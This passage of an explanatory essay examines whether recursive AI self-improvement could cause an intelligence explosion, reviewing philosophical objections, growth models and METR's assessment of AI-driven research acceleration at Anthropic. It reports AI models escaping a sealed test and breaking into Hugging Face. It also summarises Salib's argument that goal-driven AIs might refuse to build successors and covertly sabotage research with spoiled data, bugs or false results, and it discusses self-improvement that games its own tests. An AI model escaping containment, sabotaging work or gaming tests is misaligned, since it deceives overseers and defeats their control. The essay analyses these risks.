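Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but he disputes the assumptions about growth. He rejects the demanding hypothesis that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude.

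Some of his readers think this standard is too demanding. In the comments on *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, one asks why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough if people were no longer the most intelligent agents afterward. Thorstad answers that accelerating growth has to last to produce a real break in history, because otherwise the result could resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not such a break. He adds that a single great leap would avoid the problem, but that anyone who relies on one has given up on recursive self-improvement as the explanation. Another commenter suggests that for practical purposes it would be enough if AI supplied orders of magnitude more intellectual labor than people do, however intelligent each system was. Several of Thorstad's objections are much stronger against his own version of the hypothesis than against this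 weaker one.

He also argues that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence, so we should start out thinking it unlikely. The same commenter replies that world economic growth has accelerated over the long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. Thorstad's paper gives a good example of how this kind of reasoning can fail. World population growth had been accelerating, and a famous 1960 model projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. History includes both long accelerations and accelerations that stopped, so it gives little reason to start out favoring either side.

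**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by adding more labor and money, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad uses the same figures against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. Bostrom imagined a system that doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought was in line with Moore's law and advances in software, but the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant.

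This difficulty would remain if machines did the research, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher. But as a commenter on the digest points out, AI's research output might grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability takes twice as much research as the one before, but also lets the AI do four times as much research per year. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last. If the AI could do only one and a half times as much research, each doubling would take a third longer than the last. So this objection would stop an explosion in some cases and only slow it in others, depending on two rates that have to be measured. The history of chips doesn't show which case applies to AI, because the extra research effort there came mainly from hiring people and spending money, and better chips did not automatically supply more researchers.

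**Bottlenecks.** If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. AI research may face such a limit because experiments need chips, and more chips need factories, minerals and power stations. Thorstad first says that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth and later that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. These claims are compatible, because a limit of this kind allows one large increase in speed and then prevents further acceleration, which rules out the sustained explosion he defines. But a tenfold increase would still fit ten years of AI progress into one, which most people would consider explosive. Researchers can also work around a scarce resource, for example by finding methods that need fewer experiments.

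**Physical limits.** Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more densely creates problems with heat. Chalmers agrees that physics forbids infinite growth, but he replies that the limits are probably far above us, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently arrived at the highest possible intelligence. That seems right, so physical limits would end an intelligence explosion but not prevent it from starting. Up to 2030, the more relevant constraint is how quickly companies can build chip factories and power supplies, which affects the pace of progress.

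**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. If that holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

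Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use Elo points, which work like points on Epoch's index. Each one multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in those odds. Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is a reasonable candidate.

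That answers only part of the objection, because developers also spent far more on computing to get those longer horizons. Still, it suggests asking how much useful AI research a system can do for a given cost, rather than how intelligent it is. Thorstad's evidence is strongest against a loop that relies on hardware alone. Such a loop would need enormous growth in computing for each modest gain, so much of the improvement would have to come from better algorithms and training methods.

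### Fixed weights and the missing ladder

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter doubt that today's systems have a self-improvement loop. Their University of Sydney article, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), responds to Sam Altman's claim in July that we are already in the singularity. That month OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter point out that the models were exactly the same afterwards. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, stay fixed while it runs. Making it more capable takes another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of energy.

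They are right about the weights, but neither Good nor Chalmers assumed that a machine must rewrite itself as it works. Each machine in their arguments designs a separate successor, so the loop can run through a whole research organization. A company's current model writes code, produces training data and helps with experiments. The company uses the results to train a new model, which takes over the old one's work and does it better. Riemer and Peter say that models already generate training data and write code to improve the software around them, but that people still initiate every improvement. That limits how autonomous the process is, but it doesn't show that the process can't accelerate. The need for people and the time each training run takes could both slow it, depending on how much of the work they hold up.

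Riemer and Peter also object to the idea that machines could "surpass" us. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns continuously by acting in the world. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale.

Chalmers had already written a version of the argument for readers who reject a single scale of intelligence. It requires only an ability that helps systems create others with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. For example, programming ability might be linked to scientific reasoning. An AI that could do AI research better than people could start the loop even if it was very bad at unrelated tasks, such as tying shoelaces. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without a single scale, but it might improve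 a much narrower range of abilities than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and says that how closely abilities go together is an open question. He thinks an explosion in the ability to do science is more plausible than one in the ability to be happy.

### Whether skill at AI research carries over

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed accepts that companies may soon automate AI research, but denies that general superintelligence would quickly follow inside a data center cut off from the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that an isolated AI that used tests to guide its own improvement would get better at the tests, and its makers might mistake this for progress towards superintelligence.

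Reed starts from the claim that AI systems, like people, get good at what they practice. He attributes their very uneven abilities to what was in the training data. The written record of coding is the code itself, so models had an enormous amount to practice on. The record of most other work consists of descriptions and advice, and he compares training on it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Anthropic's Claude can write compellingly about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

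Reed finds the usual answers unpersuasive. Some people expect future systems to learn from far fewer examples, but he replies that this doesn't help where there are no examples. Others suggest simulating the missing experience. Reed responds that researchers inside the data center couldn't tell whether a simulation was accurate without checking it against the real thing. He cites SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing faults in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The problem is worse in markets, where no reactions to a new product exist until someone offers it to people. He also doubts that AI researchers could perfect a system that learns on the job, since they would need a wide range of real problems to compare learning methods.

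Chalmers partly answers this objection by arguing that the self-improving ability doesn't have to bring other abilities with it directly, as long as better AI researchers are also better at building systems that have those abilities. Reed's strongest reply is that a builder still has to know whether the system works. A commenter on Reed's essay has a different doubt, which is that neural networks sometimes train for a long time and then suddenly begin to handle cases they have never seen. If broad ability can arrive this way, it need not depend on collecting data for one job after another, though the commenter admits that nobody knows where the threshold lies.

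Reed calls part of his case a guess, and coding is probably not the only exception to it. Computers can check a formal mathematical proof as reliably as they can run a program, so AI should also be able to practice mathematics without much contact with the world. The isolated data center is an extreme case, because AI companies sell their models to businesses and can learn from how the models perform there. Reed expects broader abilities to arrive this way, slowly and expensively.

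His objection therefore allows for an explosion in AI research itself, but he denies that it would quickly spread to running a company or curing Alzheimer's disease. Progress there would depend on how fast the rest of the economy adopted AI. He mentions only briefly a problem within AI research. Researchers judge their progress largely by tests, so a loop that automated their work could start optimizing the wrong thing before it affected other fields.

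### Whether an AI would build its successor

Most versions of the argument assume that a machine able to build a better one would do so. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI with goals of its own would often have good reason not to. He starts from the standard case for fearing advanced AI: highly capable systems may pursue almost any goal, many goals give them reason to seize resources or resist shutdown, and nobody knows how to align them, that is, ensure they pursue the goals their makers intend. If that case is sound, a less capable AI has the same reasons as people to fear a more capable one.

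An AI that tried to avoid the danger by copying its own goal into its successor could fail, as Salib explains with the example of an AI that people train to make paper clips. Training rewards it for bending metal into the right shape, so it comes to value bending. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is now a powerful rival to the first AI for the world's metal. In a similar case on a small scale, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they later gave it more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

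What an AI does next depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing this danger, improving AI, and solving alignment. Salib considers all six orders. He thinks recognizing the danger is easiest and solving alignment hardest, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance the technology, and no one has solved alignment. If an AI gained the abilities in that order, it would understand the danger before it could build a successor, and would wait until it could do so safely. He therefore predicts progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

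He names several exceptions. An AI that solved alignment could go ahead and create a successor. People could improve AI using narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals, or build superhuman systems without any help from AI. Chalmers considered an AI's unwillingness to create successors in 2010, and thought a lack of motivation, in people or machines, was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But he noted that one system that greatly valued creating better systems might be enough to restart the process, if it came before any others that could stop it.

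The exceptions matter more than the rule for the next few years, because AI companies decide when to train a new model and their current models help when asked. Salib observes that GPT-4 could explain the argument, but explaining an argument is different from acting on it. His argument requires an AI with lasting goals that a successor might threaten, whereas Riemer and Peter say that current models have no goals of their own and act on the ones people give them. If they are right, current models have no motive to refuse to help build a successor, so Salib's objection and theirs can't both apply to the same system.

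If AI systems did acquire such goals, they might resist covertly. Salib suggests they could sabotage human research by spoiling data, adding bugs to code or producing false results. Outside observers would find it hard to tell whether research had slowed because of sabotage or because ideas were getting harder to find.

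## When the self-improvement loop accelerates and when it fades

Economists have a standard model of research in which ideas get harder to find. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies, and much recent work on an intelligence explosion adapts it to AI. Thorstad and his readers argued in words about whether AI's research output could grow faster than the difficulty of research. Jones's model expresses that question as a comparison of two numbers.

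### A model of the loop

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing to reach the same level of performance. Let R stand for research effort and t for time in years. Then

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 52% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

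growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% if research effort stays the same. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make smaller percentage gains each year, and keeping the growth rate steady would require more researchers every year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips doesn't change. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

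growth rate of A = c × A^λ / A^β = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now has two effects. It multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the next improvements are harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β shows which effect is larger. It also measures the returns to research. If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. When r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop fades, although A keeps rising.

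Take c = 0.5 a year and A = 1 at the start. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the solution is

A(t) = (1 − t/20)^(−10)

A doubles for the first time after about 1.3 years, each later doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and the formula has a finite-time singularity at year 20. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, with β = 0.8, then r is 0.75 and the solution is

A(t) = (1 + t/10)^5

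The first doubling now takes about 1.5 years, and each later one takes about 15% longer than the one before.

| Year | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 | 32 |
| 15 | 1,048,576 | 1,808 | 98 |
| 20 | no value | 22,026 | 243 |

After four years, the explosive case is less than twice as far along as the fading one. Even if AI had taken over all AI research today, people might find it hard to tell by the end of 2030 which curve they were on. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to β. It comes after 1/(c × (λ − β)) years, so raising β from 0.5 to 0.55 moves it from year 20 to year 40.

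In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this isn't strictly a model of an intelligence explosion. The number of AI researchers explodes, but none of them gets any cleverer. He therefore treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

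### What past research suggests about r

If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the two effects must have balanced, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can estimate both rates from the history of a field.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used historical estimates of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to argue that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion without new hardware. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that estimates of r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) give a substantial probability to values above 1. The same history suggests that software ideas get harder to find, so progress wouldn't accelerate if AI contributed nothing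 to the research.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed this up in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. They assumed that automation would make progress 2 to 32 times faster at first, and that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reached its limits. Drawing values at random from these ranges, they found about a 60% chance that three or more years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten or more would. Part of this compression doesn't require acceleration, because if automation makes progress eight times faster on the first day, three years' worth can fit into one year even while the loop is fading.

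These probabilities depend on ranges that the authors chose, and the data behind r are poor. Ho and Whitfill found the evidence for r above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, and concluded that experiments would help more than further analysis of the same history. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, as the paper assumes, these estimates give values of r from about 0.4, where the loop fades quickly, to 2.1, where it explodes. The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things as software.

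### More researchers, the same chips

The simple model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers supply twice as much research effort. But AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and here the stock of chips is fixed. Experiments use a lot of computing. By one estimate, OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of the models it released.

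Whether this holds the loop back depends on how easily developers can replace experiments with thinking, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally at the start, and then thinking becomes unlimited while the number of experiments stays fixed. In the standard formula, research effort can at most double if the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is 0.8, research effort can rise at most sixteenfold, which would make progress about five times faster if λ is 0.6. If the elasticity is 1 or above, research effort can grow without limit.

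Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow as models do. If researchers can test ideas on small models, they can run more tests on the same chips as software improves. If some ideas can only be judged in a full-size model, researchers can run fewer useful experiments on those chips as models grow.

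Another bottleneck could appear when developers try to use their discoveries. Improvements in training methods have so far helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this pattern were extreme, better algorithms would bring no gains until developers bought more chips, so even many AI-written ideas would leave capabilities almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers could look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

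Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI and another co-author of that paper, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that even with unlimited chips, some research steps would have to wait for others to finish. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. In Jones's equation, enough engineers could do it. In reality, they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually in several rounds, and adding people wouldn't let them start a step before the one it depends on was done. AI research has the same constraint, because parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts.

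Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which covers the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up their work and recombine the results. An example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. At any moment, the useful amount of research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. He distinguishes three cases:

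- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still occurs, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

A small difference can determine which of these cases applies. In the example with r = 1.2, suppose this limit applies from the start. If each doubling of A doubles the amount of research that can usefully run in parallel, the singularity comes at year 20. If each doubling raises that amount by only 87%, it comes at year 50. If the increase is 78%, growth is exponential and the singularity never comes.

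On Trammell's account, automated research on fixed hardware still won't explode if r is below 1, but it may not explode even if r is above 1. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their work. This might produce a large one-time jump in useful research effort. But copies also tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

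Nobody has measured the limit. Trammell proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train faster. Cunningham and colleagues report a related test by METR, in which an agent found its first improvements to NanoGPT cheaply but almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of computing. Spending on human contributors kept producing improvements for longer. The agent result comes from a single run, and it doesn't separate the effect of having too many researchers from the effect of running out of ideas.

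### The time each improvement takes

Jones's equation treats research as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an improvement helps only after developers build it into a system and start using it. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time and shows that growth cannot reach infinity unless this time rapidly approaches zero.

If every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is finite too. Suppose that in the explosive example, improvements feed back only every six months, and progress during each half-year depends on the software available at its start. At year 20, when the continuous formula reaches infinity, efficiency is about nine million times its starting level. Its growth is still accelerating, but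 it remains finite on every date.

Infinite growth in a finite time requires that the generation times add up to a finite total and that A keeps rising past every level. The speed explosion that Chalmers took from Solomonoff meets the first condition, because each generation takes half as long as the one before. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but their total grows without limit, so they fail the first condition however large the gains are. If the times shorten fast enough, even shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are sufficient, because those gains add up to more than any fixed amount.

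Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that might contribute to self-improvement run at very different speeds. Replacing the current method of printing chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it a good researcher, so those gains would soon run out unless the model itself improved.

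He therefore considers a different path plausible, in which software first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth temporarily becomes faster than exponential, until the generation time reaches its minimum. Growth then continues at a new, much higher exponential rate and later levels off, forming an S-curve.

A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued forever, the measure would still be finite on every date. Measurements also can't show what happens later, because the loop might slow down or speed up outside the observed range.

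Some measures could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model never failed at the kind of computer work METR tests, however long the task. That model might still be unable to learn new skills on the job, and other models might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

Ord warns that even if AI made research only ten times faster and growth stayed exponential, governments and companies would have little time to respond.

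### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

A tenfold speed-up that then stays constant is fast progress, but it isn't self-amplifying. Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences makes this distinction precise in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). He defines a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

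reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here a is the gain in later research productivity that an improvement in AI could bring, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment in the next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. For example, suppose a 1% improvement in AI's research ability could raise later productivity by 1.5%, but only 60% of that gain survives, leaving 0.9%. If the same improvement makes further progress 0.6% harder, the reproduction number is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and small improvements lead to larger ones in later rounds. If it makes further progress 1.2% harder, the number is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, and the effects of small improvements fade.

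In the simple growth model, AI does all the research and no gains are lost, so the reproduction number is λ/β, which is r. Burtsev's version is more useful for the present because it still applies when people do much of the work. A laboratory full of human researchers can have a high χ if they quickly check and adopt what AI produces, while a fully automated one can have a low χ if most of its output fails the tests.

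In Burtsev's basic model, more money, people or chips make everything happen faster but don't change the reproduction number, because they increase the rate at which gains return and the rate at which research gets harder in the same proportion. AI could therefore improve very quickly with a reproduction number well below 1, as long as companies kept up their spending. When the number is just above 1, the amplification is so weak that observers could mistake it for ordinary progress. Researchers can't tell from the slope of Epoch's index or METR's chart whether the number is above or below 1. They would have to measure how much each new model raises the productivity of the work on its successor.

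Burtsev also finds a limit on how fast a small lead can grow, which agrees with Ord's argument. However much a laboratory spends, the lead's growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay before improvements feed back into the loop. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead takes at least ten months to double.

The number can also fall back below 1. If a research approach has a limit, progress gets harder near it until the added difficulty cancels the feedback. A new approach might then start another burst. Burtsev illustrates this with simulations that begin in 2026. He represents artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the halfway point on his capability scale and superintelligence as 80% of the scale. To match expert surveys, he sets AGI to arrive after 24 years if there is no feedback. Superintelligence then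 takes another 72 years. Weak feedback that never pushes the number above 1 brings AGI forward by less than three years, but superintelligence by about 22 years. With the strongest feedback, superintelligence follows AGI in less than half a year.

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths in these simulations to produce different kinds of behavior, and no data yet show which is realistic, so the results aren't forecasts. They do show that the loop can matter even with a reproduction number below 1, because small speed-ups can add up over decades.

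Looking at one company at a time could also be misleading. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 further improvements there and 0.3 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory's progress would amplify itself alone, but their combined progress would, because each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two.

### A rough estimate of the loop's strength

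Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his eight co-authors tried to work out how strong the loop is now. They chose not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean such different things by it. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill sort the definitions into groups. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to better models. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Still others, including Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, require an AI that improves itself with full autonomy.

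Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI research in 2026 and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. On the loosest definition, it began long ago and could include almost any technology in history, since the technology only has to contribute to its own improvement. The strictest definition requires full automation, which doesn't guarantee acceleration. The paper focuses instead on self-sustaining acceleration.

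Acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1% increase in software efficiency raises the absolute pace of improvement, dA/dt, by more than 1%. The percentage increase in pace for each 1% increase in efficiency is called an elasticity. It combines the direct effect of past discoveries on later ones (1 − β in the simple model) and the indirect effect through more capable AI (λ). The elasticity is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 in the example with r = 1.2, and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 in the fading example.

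In 2026, AI does only part of the research, so the authors rearrange the condition into three factors that people can try to measure:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor at 1, because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. For the third, they use Epoch's index, on which a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, which is about 15% per point. They compare this threshold with the productivity gains reported so far. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold gain in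 productivity, which is about 9% per point when spread over the 16 points.

On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. The fourfold gain is probably too high, as the authors say, because it comes from the staff's own judgment and covers human tasks, which are only one part of research effort. A lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the authors believe the effect per point has been rising, so the last few points may have brought much more than the first few.

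The result also depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year rather than threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the conclusion reverses. The lower estimate seems to fit the record better. With training compute growing four- or fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, a tripling of efficiency would add about 17 points a year to Epoch's index and a tenfold increase would add about 25, while Epoch measured 14 to 15. This check assumes that the compute trend has continued, and there is little data on training compute since 2024. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that progress in 2026 is not yet self-sustaining.

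Even if a result is above the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. AI may speed up only some parts of development, and the others would then limit progress, as in Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become only twice as efficient. The authors expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as when engineers make existing code run faster. Testing a new model design takes many more resources. The loop could also improve the skills that AI research needs while other skills lag behind, which is close to Reed's objection.

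More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable AI. The fuller model adds this revenue loop to the software loop, and in principle it could sustain acceleration even if software research alone could not. But it works more slowly, and AI companies still pay for much of their growth with investors' money rather than their own revenue. As long as that continues, rising investment comes partly from outside the loop and could stop if investors changed their minds.

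Cunningham and Whitfill say in their note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies hold most of the figures that would narrow this uncertainty: how quickly their software has become more efficient since 2024, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

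## How much AI is speeding up AI research

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let staff from METR, the non-profit that produced the time horizons, study figures of this kind. They examined the company's research from August 12 to October 29 and published their conclusions on November 5. They judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably comes from AI. This is the most direct evidence yet of how strong the loop is, but it covers only one company and readers have to take much of it on trust.

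### What METR saw at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied test scores for models it hadn't released, records of how efficient its training methods had become, and figures on computing, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

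METR's main measure of capability was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Because the index is roughly logarithmic, this is a larger change than it sounds. If time horizons were doubling every four months, twice that pace would mean doubling every two months, and the tasks AI can complete would get 64 times longer in a year instead of eight times longer. METR's own tasks are too short to check this.

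The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR gives these three the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's previous estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR said its figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

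The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects fast progress and finds METR's conclusion unsurprising. But he concedes that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, which would mean that the evidence against a single jump comes from systems outsiders can't test.

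### How far the doubling depends on the method

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the scores. Lorica notes that other reasonable ways give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic's pace has hardly changed. METR thinks the true figure is probably around 2 but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3, and its team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

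Lorica also reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. This matters because a company can speed up simply by catching up with its competitors. Suppose the best models in the world gain 15 points a year, and one company has always trailed them by 12 points. If it draws level in one year, it gains 27 points, which is 1.8 times its old pace, even though the best models have improved no faster than before.

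METR acknowledges something close to this, since it lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. The best score from any company on the public Epoch index has risen at much the same rate since 2024, which also fits a smaller acceleration better. But the index doesn't include Anthropic's unreleased models, so it can't settle the matter. The lower figure is more relevant to AI as a whole, while the higher one may more accurately describe what is happening inside Anthropic.

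Another weakness is that AECI consists largely of tasks with answers that graders can check, which are the easiest tasks for developers to train models on. Progress on vaguer tasks could be slower. METR also gives reasons to suspect an error in the other direction. AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's practical usefulness grew, and some of the growth rates METR examined had recently risen again.

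### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Before the study, METR had reason to think any large acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, since ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on adding compute. Without faster compute growth, the company would have had to increase some other input a great deal. Its use of AI is the obvious candidate, and the interviews and surveys also supported this explanation.

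This argument relies partly on ruling out other explanations, and some remain possible. A new training method can raise the pace for years even if AI did none of the research behind it. Epoch AI found that a one-off jump plus a faster trend best fit the earlier acceleration, and that both arrived with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR itself thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

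If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, the company would now be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a smaller effect than the headline suggests. The total effect is a little larger because the old pace already included some help from AI. If the current pace is instead 1.3 times the old one, METR's low figure, the same calculation gives an effect of 1.2 times. With METR's high figure of 3 times, it gives 2.1 times.

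This helps explain an apparent reversal. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident in that judgment than before, because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. Three months later, METR reported a doubling. The two statements could both be true, because Anthropic was comparing its research with the same research done without AI, whereas METR was comparing the company's progress with its progress in an earlier period.

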